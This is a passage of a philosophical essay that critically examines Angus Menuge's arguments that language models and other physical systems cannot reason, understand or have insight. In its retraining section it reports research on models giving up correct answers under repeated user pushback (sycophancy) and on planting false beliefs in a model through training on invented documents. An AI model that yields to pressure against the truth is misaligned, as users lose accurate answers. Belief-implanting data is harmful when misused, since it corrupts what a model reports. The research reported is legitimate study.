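# Angus Menuge's arguments that machines cannot think, understand or reason

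## What Menuge opposes, and the argument from reason behind his case

Angus Menuge is a philosopher of mind at Concordia University Wisconsin. He argues that computers do not think, understand or reason, and that humans can do so only because they have an immaterial soul. His main statement on current AI is *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* (2025), a paper in the journal *Religions*. It lists five powers that he thinks physical systems will probably never have: insight into truth, "meta-insight" (seeing where a set of instructions leads), free will, access to necessary truths, and a kind of creativity that does more than recombine old ideas. The paper builds on an older argument that materialism (the view that the physical world is all there is) cannot account for reasoning.

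Menuge grew up in England, studied at Warwick and took a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to Chesterton House (2013), which hosted one of his lectures. In a podcast interview, ID the Future's *Angus Menuge* (2026), he said he had taught at Concordia for 35 years, specialises in mind and agency, and compared minds with machines in his early research. He joined the Lutheran Church – Missouri Synod as an adult. According to his biography for KFUO's *Lutherans in Education*, his faith still lacked an intellectual foundation until he read C. S. Lewis, the Oxford scholar and Christian writer who was also his source for the argument from reason.

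He also defends intelligent design, the claim that some features of nature come from an intelligent cause and not from undirected processes, and this bears on what he says about machines. In Apologetics 315's *Angus Menuge Interview Transcript*, posted in 2014, he says that designing anything takes the same power as human choice, which is the power to pursue a goal without being compelled by earlier causes. If human agency turned out to be mechanical, design theorists would lose their one clear example of a cause with this power.

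### Anthropic mechanism

Menuge attacks a view he calls anthropic mechanism, the claim that we can explain everything about a human being in mechanical terms. ("Anthropic" here means "concerning humans", not the AI company.) He traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is only "reckoning", or computation, and to the eighteenth-century French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who reduced the soul to an "enlightened machine". For a long time the idea was hard to believe, because people can do indefinitely many jobs and a machine such as a clock or a sewing machine does only one.

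Alan Turing removed that difficulty in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing showed that one such machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. Mechanists now had a general-purpose machine to compare people with. Menuge describes the computational theory of mind as the view that a human being is a Turing machine made of flesh.

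Functionalism, a broader view, defines a mental state by what it does in a system, so anything organised in the right way has that state, whatever its material. Pain, for instance, is whatever state is typically caused by damage and leads to wincing and avoidance. In an undated essay on agency, Menuge explains why the view caught on. Earlier materialists had equated each type of mental state with a type of brain state, but creatures with quite different brains can feel pain. Functionalists could let the material vary, just as people can build a mousetrap in many ways.

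His objection is a dilemma about the word "function". If a function is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, a creature could have all the right mappings and feel nothing, and a computer with a large enough database could answer every question about baseball without having any baseball concepts. If a function is instead a contribution to a system's goals, the functionalist has put goals into nature, which Menuge thinks a materialist may not do. Many functionalists would dispute the second part of this dilemma. Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, and explain this by the history of selection that kept hearts around, without assuming that anybody had a goal in mind. Menuge's case depends on denying that such "purposes" are real.

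Menuge thinks the baseball computer lacks intentionality, the philosopher's word for aboutness. A thought can be about next summer's holiday, a number or a centaur. Menuge asks how a physical relation could connect a thought to something that is in the future, outside space and time, or nowhere at all. He applies this to strong AI, the American philosopher John Searle's term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Weak AI is the more modest claim that the computer simulates one. *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* attributes to its opponents a belief in "Strong AGI", which combines strong AI with artificial general intelligence, the idea of a system able to work in any field. These are separate ideas, since someone may expect machines to outdo people at everything and have no opinion on whether machines understand any of it.

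The new evidence for mechanism comes from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, in effect a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, developers usually train the model further on sample answers, people's ratings, and mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check. To write, the finished model picks a token using its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights normally stay fixed at this stage, though Menuge's paper describes them as "in constant flux".

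Menuge accepts that these systems have picked up rules of grammar that nobody programmed into them, and that a person would need intelligence to produce what they produce. (His main example is GPT-4, a 2023 model now several generations old.) But he denies that the output is a sign of reasoning, on grounds that go back about twenty years.

### *Agents Under Fire*

Menuge's 2004 book *Agents Under Fire* defends the ordinary idea that people act for reasons. His essay gives the example of Hans, who sets up a ladder because he believes his gutters are clogged and wants to save them from ice. Menuge argues that materialists can either reject Hans's belief and desire, which he calls strong agent reductionism, or keep them and explain them in physical terms, which he calls weak agent reductionism. According to Luke Nix's chapter-by-chapter summary in Apologetics 315's *Book Review*, Menuge thinks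 these are the only choices and that both fail.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, who represent the first view, hold that beliefs and desires belong to an outdated theory which brain science will replace. Menuge replies that brain science works at the wrong level. A wave, a hug and a greeting card involve different movements and so different patterns of neural activity, yet all are greetings, united only by the intention to greet. He adds that the Churchlands' view undercuts science. If nobody has beliefs or reasons, no scientist has ever designed an experiment or accepted a theory because of the evidence.

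Another of Menuge's main opponents is Daniel Dennett, who accepted that people have beliefs and purposes but derived them from natural selection. Dennett called natural selection "Mother Nature" and held that, in a thin sense, it "chooses" what serves an organism. Menuge accuses him of using the name for two different things: actual natural selection, which has no goals and so cannot explain anyone's purposes, and a mythical being that could explain them because it has a mind of its own.

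Nix lists another objection from the book, that Mother Nature cannot be the source of true agency because it has none itself. This is hard to reconcile with Menuge's defence of the soul. When people ask how an immaterial mind could move a body so unlike it, he answers, following David Hume, that effects need not resemble their causes. If that is right, a process without goals may produce creatures with goals. Menuge can still object that Dennett has not shown how this happens, but dualists, who hold that mind and body are different kinds of thing, have not shown how a soul moves a neuron either.

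### Two arguments from reason

The argument from reason is a family of arguments, and Menuge uses two. The epistemological one is that if materialism is true, we cannot trust our reasoning. Natural causes have no goals and do not respond to logic, so faculties produced only by such causes give no assurance of truth. Lewis put forward a version in *Miracles* (1947). The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga later gave it a probabilistic form, which the naturalist philosopher Oppy sets out in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason*. Plantinga holds that if naturalism and the evolutionary account of our faculties are both true, the faculties behind our metaphysical beliefs are unlikely to be reliable. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to doubt that those faculties are reliable, and therefore to doubt all their metaphysical beliefs, including naturalism.

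Materialists usually reply that evolution or experience would make our thinking fairly reliable. Menuge told Apologetics 315 that neither answer is good enough. Natural selection acts on behaviour, he argues, so an animal could believe that lions are shrubberies and still survive as long as it kept away from them. Experience gives us only associations, so someone who has burned a hand on a red stove ring will shrink from a cold ring that a prankster has painted red. He adds that neither evolution nor experience could show that a conclusion *must* follow from its premises.

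Oppy's answer to a similar argument by J. P. Moreland also applies to the lion example. If one kind of creature sees large things as small and its rivals see sizes correctly, the first will keep making mistakes about what to fight, flee and eat. Similarly, an animal that took lions for shrubberies would have to fear shrubberies to stay alive, so it would also run from real ones. False beliefs can guide an animal well in one situation, but it is hard for them to do so in many. The worry is stronger for beliefs that don't affect survival, such as metaphysical ones, and Oppy agrees that people are unreliable about those. He points out that metaphysicians agree on little, and says this is as awkward for theists as for naturalists.

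Menuge's second argument is more ambitious. Menuge (2011), in *The ontological argument from reason*, contends that if materialism is true there is no reasoning to trust. "Ontological" means here that the argument is about what sort of being a reasoner has to be; it has no connection with Anselm's proof of God. The interview works from Lewis's favourite inference: A equals B, B equals C, so A equals C. In numbered form the argument runs:

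1. To draw a conclusion from premises, a single subject must hold the premises together at one time.
2. That same subject must last long enough to draw the conclusion.
3. The subject must draw it by active power, which is the power to start or redirect an action without earlier causes making it do so.
4. If materialism is true, nothing has this unity, this persistence or this power. The brain is a set of parallel processes in constant change, and each event in it is the passive effect of earlier ones.
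5. So if materialism is true, nobody reasons.
6. People do reason.
7. So materialism is false.

From here Menuge goes on to the soul, a unified mental substance, as the thing that does the reasoning.

The first two premises are plausible. If one person believes that A equals B and another believes that B equals C, neither can conclude that A equals C. Menuge quotes Dennett and Steven Pinker against their own position, since both say that the brain has no central self. But premise 4 does not follow from that. A parallel system can use two pieces of information to produce one result without sending them to a single place, and a living body lasts for decades while its matter is replaced. A materialist can say that a reasoner has this kind of unity. Menuge needs to show that reasoning requires a stricter unity, and his example does not show this.

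### Causes and reasons

Premise 3 raises the central issue for the whole family of arguments, which is whether a thought that has a physical cause can also have a reason. The classic criticism came from Elizabeth Anscombe, then a young philosopher at Oxford, who read a paper against Lewis to the university's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. Lewis had written that no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. Anscombe replied that natural causes are non-rational, not irrational. She argued that we should doubt a belief when we know that its particular cause tends to produce unreasonable beliefs, but not merely because it has a cause. A full account of what produced a belief need not rule out an account of what supports it, because these are separate questions.

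Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, compared the two editions of the book and found that Lewis accepted the correction but kept his conclusion. For the 1960 edition, Lewis replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five and distinguished two senses of "because". In "Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster", the word introduces a cause, while in "Grandfather must be ill because he has not got up", it introduces a ground for believing that he is ill. As an essay at Internet Infidels, a secularist website, reconstructs the argument, naturalism implies that the causal chain behind a belief runs back to the Big Bang and would produce the belief even if the grounds were absent, so the grounds play no part in producing it.

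Identity theorists, who hold that mental states are brain states, reply that if grasping the premises *is* a brain process, nobody can remove the grasp and leave the cause in place. Moore (2022), in *The Argument from Reason and the Dual Process Reply*, argues that this does not rescue physicalism. In his example, Tran believes that Socrates is mortal because all humans are mortal and Socrates is human. Physicalists say that a brain state P1 fixes Tran's reason, and that P1 is enough to cause the brain state P2 that fixes his conclusion. If so, the reason itself seems to play no part in producing the conclusion, yet knowledge requires that it play one. A juror who has heard good evidence of innocence, but believes the defendant is innocent because of a horoscope, does not know that the defendant is innocent. Moore adds that neurons exchange charges and chemicals, and that no logical relations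 appear at that level.

That last point is weaker than it seems, because addition does not appear in a description of a calculator's transistors either, and the calculator still adds. Menuge would answer that the calculator merely operates in accordance with arithmetic because somebody designed it to, and that nobody thinks it reasons for itself. The dispute is therefore about what reasoning for oneself requires.

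Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a world where everything has prior causes, say that free will requires responsiveness to reasons. An addict who keeps taking cocaine whatever the arguments against it lacks this responsiveness, while someone who stops because they see that the drug is killing them has it. Menuge says that such accounts either rely on something non-natural without acknowledging it or fail to distinguish an agent's reasoning from "compulsive rationality" that merely occurs in a brain. In the interview he illustrates the point with Searle's example of a paranoiac who treats every kindness as a trick and suspects that the cupcakes are poisoned.

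The paranoiac is a poor example because compatibilists test whether a person responds to evidence, and he doesn't. Menuge needs an example of someone who weighs every reason correctly but is determined by prior causes to do so. It is far from obvious that such a person would not be reasoning. People who follow a proof often report that they cannot help accepting its conclusion, and nobody takes this to show that they aren't reasoning. Still, defenders of naturalism have more to explain. Anscombe herself thought Lewis's revision an improvement, and she wrote in 1981 that nobody had yet answered his question of how the grounds for a belief connect with its actually occurring.

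### The step to AI

In the 2025 paper Menuge applies the same reasoning to machines. For each of the five powers, call it X, the argument has this shape:

1. No physical system can do X.
2. Human beings do X.
3. So human beings are not wholly physical.

The first premise covers far more than computers. Menuge writes of "adaptive physical systems", meaning anything physical that can pick up new patterns and give new responses, and he explicitly includes brains. He told the ID the Future podcast that his big target is any materialism on which people are nothing but an arrangement of physical parts.

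A physicalist who agrees that people do X can therefore argue for the opposite conclusion: human beings do X, human beings are wholly physical, so some physical systems do X and the first premise is false. Both arguments are valid, and the failings of LLMs cannot show which is sound. A language model might lack insight because of how engineers built it, while a brain, built differently, has it. To support the first premise, Menuge has to rely on the older argument's general claims about matter: that physical states are not about anything, that physical causes are always passive, and that nothing physical can make contact with numbers or logical relations. Those claims were in dispute long before language models existed.

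Even if the conclusion about human beings is correct, it does not prove that machines will never think. Turing made this point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), in reply to the objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives to humans but not to machines. He argued that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant if it had a suitable brain, and that much the same goes for a machine. Its builders would no more usurp God's power than parents do; they would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". Against this, Menuge holds that a machine is a collection of parts assembled from outside, not the kind of unified thing that could have powers of its own. But this is a separate claim about machines that does not follow from dualism.

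## Why he says language models do not understand what they say

The first of Menuge's five powers is insight, by which he means understanding why a statement is true rather than just arriving at it. For example, someone who comes upon burning cars has found a truth, and they gain insight into it when they learn that a petrol tanker jackknifed and another vehicle hit it. On the ID the Future podcast, he compared truth without insight to stumbling over gold bullion in a dark basement without knowing it is treasure.

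His test case in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* is modus ponens, the rule that "if P then Q" and "P" together give "Q". If it is raining, the street is wet; it is raining; so the street is wet. He contrasts it with a fallacy that looks much like it, affirming the consequent: if it is raining, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it is raining. (Somebody may have been washing a car.)

Menuge grants that an LLM can pick up modus ponens from its training text, and perhaps check whether other reasoning obeys it. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 25 models with human speakers in four languages and found that some of the models followed the logician's definition of "if" perfectly. People read more into the word. When told that they will get $50 if they mow the lawn, they assume that they won't get the money if they don't mow it.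 But beginning logic students can often use a rule before they see why it works, and Menuge gives three reasons for thinking that an LLM never sees why.

### The stopped clock

His first reason is that the model is right by accident. If its developers had trained it on carefully chosen examples of bad reasoning, the same method would have taught it to affirm the consequent. Menuge compares this to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. Someone who looks at it at one of those moments gets the correct time but does not know the time, because the clock is unreliable.

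But a pupil with a bad teacher would also have learned the fallacy, and in the same way that other pupils learn, by believing the teacher. We don't conclude from this that pupils with good teachers know nothing. Similarly, people can learn the time from a working clock that was set properly, even though it would show the wrong time if its owner had set it wrongly. The stopped clock is unreliable because its hands would point to the same place whatever the time was. So Menuge needs to show that an LLM's actual training is unresponsive to truth, not just that different training would have misled it.

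Some evidence supports him about models trained only on text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would assign the correct solution a probability of 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights assigned it 59%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size in the main experiment did not favour the correct solution (43.5% to 48.8%). Affirming the consequent is a consistent error of this kind. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a model trained only to continue text reaches valid conclusions as a by-product of sounding plausible. A good textbook may print a wrong answer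 to explain the mistake, so a model that imitates textbooks well may also produce a wrong answer.

Chan and his co-authors add that the same cannot be assumed of models after further training that rewards successful answers. A model that affirmed the consequent would keep failing the mathematics and programming problems in that training, so the training would discourage the habit, much as a teacher's marking does. Menuge mentions this kind of reinforcement only in passing.

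He could answer that the student eventually checks the rule for herself. She writes a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for P and Q, and sees that the conclusion is never false when both premises are true. A current model can write that table too. If this still isn't insight, the reason must be that the model does not understand the table, not that it might have had worse training.

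### Retraining the model

Menuge takes his second reason from Plato, who wrote in the *Meno* that true opinions run away from people's minds until they tie them down by working out why they are true. Menuge says a student who has followed the proof that modus ponens never leads from truth to falsehood will not give up the rule, even after months of exposure to bad arguments. But an LLM retrained on enough fallacies, he says, will "quickly abandon the rule". He told the podcast that this proves "pretty conclusively" that the LLM never understood the rule.

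This is not a fair comparison. The student hears the fallacies and judges them, whereas retraining changes the weights that the model would use to judge anything. That is closer to a brain injury. A stroke can leave a logician unable to use modus ponens, but this doesn't show that she never understood it. (Menuge also holds, when he discusses loops, that a machine with altered instructions is a different machine, which would make the retrained model poor evidence about the original.) A fair comparison would leave the model's weights alone and put the bad arguments in its prompt.

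Researchers have done this with facts and puzzles, though not with modus ponens itself. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 200 questions, then had a scripted user push an answer for three turns. If the question had a right answer, the user pushed a wrong one. The 13 versions of the script included plain repetition, eight kinds of fallacy and four emotional appeals. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the models gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3% of conversations. On hard logic puzzles they gave in 29.7% of the time, but mostly on puzzles they could not solve anyway (35.5%, compared with 3.5% on puzzles they could solve reliably). Fallacies worked slightly less well than repetition.

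Yang and colleagues then let two of the models reason for as long as their settings allowed. In nearly 1,200 conversations about reasoning problems, neither model accepted a wrong answer. Even with reasoning off, models that resisted the wrong answer often quoted the clue it contradicted, which looks rather like Plato's tether.

Models have done less well in other tests. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, gave older models up to three fallacious arguments against answers they had got right. On one set of questions, GPT-4 avoided switching to the wrong answer in 71% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 90%. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put nine reasoning models through eight rounds of challenges such as "Are you sure?" Average accuracy under pressure ranged from 86% to 99%, and Claude 4.5 scored lowest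 despite starting with the highest accuracy. So some models do abandon correct answers, and Menuge may fairly say that a person with insight would keep them.

But people with insight do not always keep accepting a rule, even modus ponens. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee, who certainly knew the proof, published what he took to be a counterexample in ordinary English. Shortly before the 1980 US presidential election, the Republican Ronald Reagan led the Democrat Jimmy Carter in the polls, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, and also that a Republican would win. Yet it was not reasonable to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because Carter would have been much more likely to win. Many philosophers reject McGee's diagnosis, but nobody thinks he failed to understand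 the rule.

Retraining is also harder than Menuge suggests. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama 3.3 70B on false facts, using 40,000 invented documents for each. The retrained model adopted plausible falsehoods and defended them in debate, but it was less consistent about falsehoods that contradicted basic science. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

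Telling a model something false has much less effect. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that a model with 8 billion weights treated a false fact in its prompt as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. After they trained it on documents about 10,000 other false facts, it did so in 86%. These experiments concerned facts, and with enough training engineers could surely make a model drop a rule of logic too. But the results suggest that the other things a model has learned can help it retain a fact or rule, so how quickly one can remove something depends on what it is.

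### The Chinese Room

Menuge's third reason is that an LLM understands nothing it writes. He says it handles tokens as uninterpreted series of characters. It can calculate that "mat" is more likely than "aardvark" to follow "The cat sat on the" without knowing what a cat is or what sitting involves. He concludes that its states lack intentionality (they are not about cats or anything else), and that without intentionality it can have no insight, even into the fact that the cat sat on the mat.

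Menuge supports his argument with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment from Searle's 1980 paper *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, which include a story and some questions about it. He follows an English rule book to choose which characters to send back, based only on the shapes of those he receives. The rules are so good that his replies read like a native speaker's, but he does not know that they are replies or that there was a story. Yet he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because rules about the shapes of symbols (syntax) do not supply their meanings (semantics).

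Defenders of the systems reply agree that the man does not understand Chinese. They say that he is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rule book, the notes and the stored data, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

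Searle's critics say that this does not follow. A person's brain uses small differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away things are, though the person cannot do that calculation or even notice it happening. Similarly, something in Searle might understand Chinese even though he does not. Instincts about such a strange case are also hard to trust. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, so a man doing one a second would need more than 6,000 years to produce it. Searle could fairly answer that doing the calculations faster would not add any meaning, and his critics still have to explain what does add it.

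Menuge's paper uses the Chinese Room without discussing the systems reply. On the podcast, a host, the engineer Robert Marks, raised a version of it. He attributed to Dennett and the futurist Ray Kurzweil the idea that understanding might appear if enough people were in the room, perhaps a thousand, and dismissed this as a belief that "something magic is going to happen". But according to the systems reply, even one man with the right rule book would be part of a system that understands. Marks gave no argument against this.

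The robot reply is that the program lacks contact with things, and that putting the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs would connect its symbol for "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera would only send more symbols into the room. The man would shuffle them as before, without knowing that some came from a camera and that others moved the robot's arms. Philosophers who think that meaning depends on causal links reply that the man's ignorance of the links doesn't matter. Many current models train on images and sound as well as text, so they are no longer very far from the imagined robot.

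Menuge comes closest to this reply when he says that even if causal contact with the world gave an LLM "some basic intentionality", it would not explain insight into abstract relations. Modus ponens has no location, so a camera cannot capture it. This objection differs from Searle's. It leaves open whether a machine could understand "The cat sat on the mat", and it applies to brains as much as to computers.

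Searle argued only against strong AI. He held that brains are machines and that they think because of their biology. Menuge needs the much stronger claim that no physical system can understand anything without help from a soul, and the Chinese Room does not support it.

### Does the output mean anything?

Philosophers also disagree about whether the words an LLM produces mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't. "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they say the speaker's intention settles which. Marks on paper, they argue, mean nothing until somebody intends to use them according to the conventions of some language. LLMs cannot have such intentions, because training gives them information only about which tokens tend to go together. The same kind of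 network can learn from protein sequences, and nothing in it indicates whether its numbers stand for words or amino acids. We read meaning into its output, as we might if an ant left a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence.

Part of this argument relies on a doubtful account of how language models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that an LLM encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true when the token enters the network, but later layers adjust the vector based on the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves soon has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about baseball.

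They have a better argument, which starts by supposing that people had written all the same sentences but meant wildly different things by them. An LLM trained on those sentences would have ended up with the same weights, so its workings cannot depend on what the sentences mean. But Hilary Putnam drew a different lesson from a similar case about people. He imagined a planet where the stuff called "water" is chemically different from ours. Its inhabitants could be just like us on the inside and still mean something different by the word. This suggests that meaning depends partly on one's surroundings, but not that their words or ours mean nothing.

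Several defenders of LLMs build on Putnam's view, which is called externalism. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen describe someone whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence on a website. When she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. An LLM gets its words from the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that she must at least intend to use the name as others do, since she could instead decide to call her pet aardvark "Peano". The disagreement is about how little can count as an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they have no clear argument that LLMs can have even a minimal intention, but know of none that they can't.

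Cappelen and Dever (2025) make the much bolder claim in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT understands questions, has beliefs and talks about the world, and they treat this as something its users observe every day. They think people's reactions to an imaginary man in a room are almost no evidence compared with billions of real conversations. They are right that nobody needs a theory of reference to accept that people can talk about Paris. But in the 1960s people also felt understood by ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions, so the fact that many people feel understood by ChatGPT is not strong evidence that they are.

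Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that words depend on an existing language for their meaning, so an LLM's output can be meaningful even if the LLM has no thoughts. A bus timetable is likewise meaningful although it understands nothing. Menuge could accept this more modest view. He already allows that the output means something to human readers, but denies that it means anything to the model.

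Some philosophers hold that logical words get their meaning from the rules for using them. This bears directly on his test case, because a model that reliably followed rules like modus ponens would then mean "if" by "if". Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an AND-gate, a circuit component, follows the rules for "and" but only switches voltages. The comparison would be closer if models handled logic as simply as a switch does, which researchers can now check by examining the models' internal workings.

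### What researchers find inside the models

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, gave two models more than 10,000 short arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The arguments included modus ponens and affirming the consequent, and some used made-up words. About halfway through each network, a simple statistical test on its internal activity separated valid arguments from invalid ones almost perfectly. The researchers then deleted two of the 4,096 dimensions of that activity in one model and one dimension in the other. The models' judgements of validity fell to about chance, while their general knowledge, memory and multiplication largely survived. The effect also held for arguments with made-up words, so the models were not just recalling familiar sentences. Still, the deleted dimensions may encode only the verdict, not the process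 of reaching it.

There is also evidence about word meanings and truth. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when they asked a Claude model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, largely the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold" in each language. In the original model that Sutradhar and Roger studied, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a readout of the middle layers while the model processed answers based on a false statement.

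These findings don't fit Menuge's description of tokens as series of characters, since the English and Chinese words for "small" share no characters. But he would probably not count the findings as evidence of understanding. If physical states are never about anything, as he holds, then researchers could not show that a machine understands by examining its internal workings, or that a person does by scanning their brain.

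Yet when the podcast's hosts asked what would prove him wrong, he described something observable, a system that finds a rule by itself, establishes for itself that the rule is true, and then does not abandon it. He added that as long as retraining can make the system lose the rule, it has only opinion, not knowledge. That addition spoils the test, because any network with adjustable weights would fail however much it understood, and a model whose weights nobody could alter would pass the last part even if it understood nothing. A more informative test would keep the weights fixed, have a model work out why a rule is true, and then try to argue it out of the rule. The two models that Yang and colleagues ran at maximum reasoning passed something close to this test, but with answers to puzzles rather than a rule they had found for themselves.

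## Loops, free will and moral decisions

The second power Menuge describes is meta-insight, the ability to see where a set of statements or instructions leads. His example is a joke that a colleague put in the index of a book. One entry read "Infinite loop: see vicious circle", and another read "Vicious circle: see infinite loop". A reader who looks up either one soon realises that the search will never end, and gives up.

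A computer program can contain the same joke. If step 1 is "go to step 2" and step 2 is "go to step 1", the computer will alternate between them until the user or the operating system ends the process. Menuge says that a looping program normally cannot stop itself, whereas the reader can stop without help. He takes this as a strong sign that the reader is something independent of the instructions she was following.

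But the index entries are text that a person reads, while the two steps are the program itself. The fair comparison is with an LLM that reads the same entries, and any current chatbot can point out that they refer to each other. The entries also couldn't trap the LLM as the two steps trap a program, because the network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, even when the text describes an endless task.

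LLMs get stuck in a different way. They sometimes write the same thing over and over because each repetition makes another more likely. In August 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted transcripts in which it called itself a disgrace dozens of times, and a Google manager blamed an "infinite looping bug". AI agents, which are LLMs that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, may also keep retrying a command that has already failed. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a separate loop detector that interrupts the model when it repeats itself, which is the kind of outside help Menuge has in mind.

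Models also abandon unproductive work without such help. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that one of its models had begun to stop partway through problems and reassess its approach. DeepSeek had rewarded the model for correct answers in the required format, without giving it worked examples of this behaviour. So some models, like people, get out of some loops.

### Can a machine stop itself?

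Menuge discusses a limit on what programs can do, which Turing proved in 1936. No program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually halt or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D. Given the text of any program, D would run H to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text, and then do the opposite. D would run for ever if H output "yes", and halt if H output "no". If D were given its own text, H's output about D would therefore be wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

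Menuge concedes that people can't always tell whether they are in a loop either, and suggests that the US tax code might defeat anyone. He also accepts that extra software called an error-handler can catch many loops, for instance by checking whether the variable that should end the loop ever changes. Yet he told ID the Future that no machine can solve the halting problem for itself, while humans "halt themselves all the time". Halting is a different ability from predicting whether a program will halt, which is what Turing's proof is about. A program that gives up after a thousand attempts halts without predicting anything.

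Menuge's main argument comes from the Oxford philosopher John Lucas, who held in 1961 that a machine's instructions define it, so adding, removing or altering an instruction makes a different machine. Suppose that program M cannot detect its own loops, and a programmer adds an error-handler, E, that can. M still cannot get itself out of a loop, because M plus E is a new machine, M*. If M* falls into a loop that E misses, it will need another error-handler and become yet another machine. A conscious person, by contrast, can examine their own performance and remain the same person. When the podcast's hosts asked Menuge what would prove him wrong, he described a machine that recognises it is in a loop and breaks out with no added code.

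But programmers can include E from the start. M* is then the original machine, and it can leave a loop without anyone adding anything. It will have blind spots, but Menuge admits that people do too. DeepSeek's model is a harder case for him because it has no separate error-handler, and the same network produces both a line of reasoning and the sentence that abandons it.

Lucas's principle also conflicts with Menuge's retraining argument. An LLM's weights are the nearest thing it has to instructions, so retraining would make a new machine. Menuge could reply that the weights are only data, and that the real instructions are the much shorter program that multiplies and adds them. That would save the retraining argument, but the model would then also remain the same machine after training that teaches it to leave loops, and Menuge could no longer say that only a different machine could leave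 them.

### The built-in error-handler

A functionalist may suggest that people are simply machines with a good error-handler built in. Menuge answers in *Powers of the Soul Beyond AI* that machines consist of separable parts and consciousness does not. A technician could remove the error-handler E and leave the machine M running, but a thought cannot exist apart from someone who thinks it. Two people may agree that the American football season is too long, yet each has their own thought, just as two people with identical pains have two pains. He adds that thinking something new doesn't turn a person into somebody else.

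Thoughts need an owner, but that owner may have parts. A dent cannot exist without the car it is in, and the car has many parts. Brain damage also suggests that the ability to correct oneself can be lost while other abilities remain. In a well-known card-sorting test, the examiner changes the rule without warning, and some patients with frontal-lobe damage keep using the old rule even while they say it is wrong. Menuge could reply that the damage only prevents the soul from using a power it still has, but then no pattern of damage could count against his view.

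He has also cited epilepsy patients who had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. According to Mind Matters, a website of the Discovery Institute, he holds that they still have a single consciousness. These patients seem unified in everyday life, but in some experiments a patient's left hand picks out an object that the patient denies having seen. Researchers still disagree about what this means.

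Menuge thinks meta-insight requires self-consciousness, so he also needs to show that machines are not conscious. He used to be more cautious about this. In Mind Matters' *Can We Apply Tests for Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), he explained that we attribute minds to other people because they resemble us in every other way that matters, and that a robot that exclaims "ow" and pulls its hand away from something hot does not resemble us enough. But he allowed that there might be something it is like to be the robot, in which case we would be "permanently agnostic" about it.

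The 2025 paper goes beyond Menuge's earlier agnosticism. It claims there is good reason to think computational systems have no consciousness of any kind, because they are shifting collections of parallel processes with no single subject. But Menuge says much the same about the brain when he argues for a soul, so the argument gives people who don't already believe in souls little reason to abandon that agnosticism.

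Menuge then moves from loops to instructions in general. Conscious beings can disobey instructions. For example, drivers exceed speed limits, and hunters shoot "No hunting" signs. People can even reject a conclusion that follows by modus ponens, if they decide that a premise must be false. He thinks this shows that our instructions do not define us, whereas a computer must carry out whatever instructions it receives.

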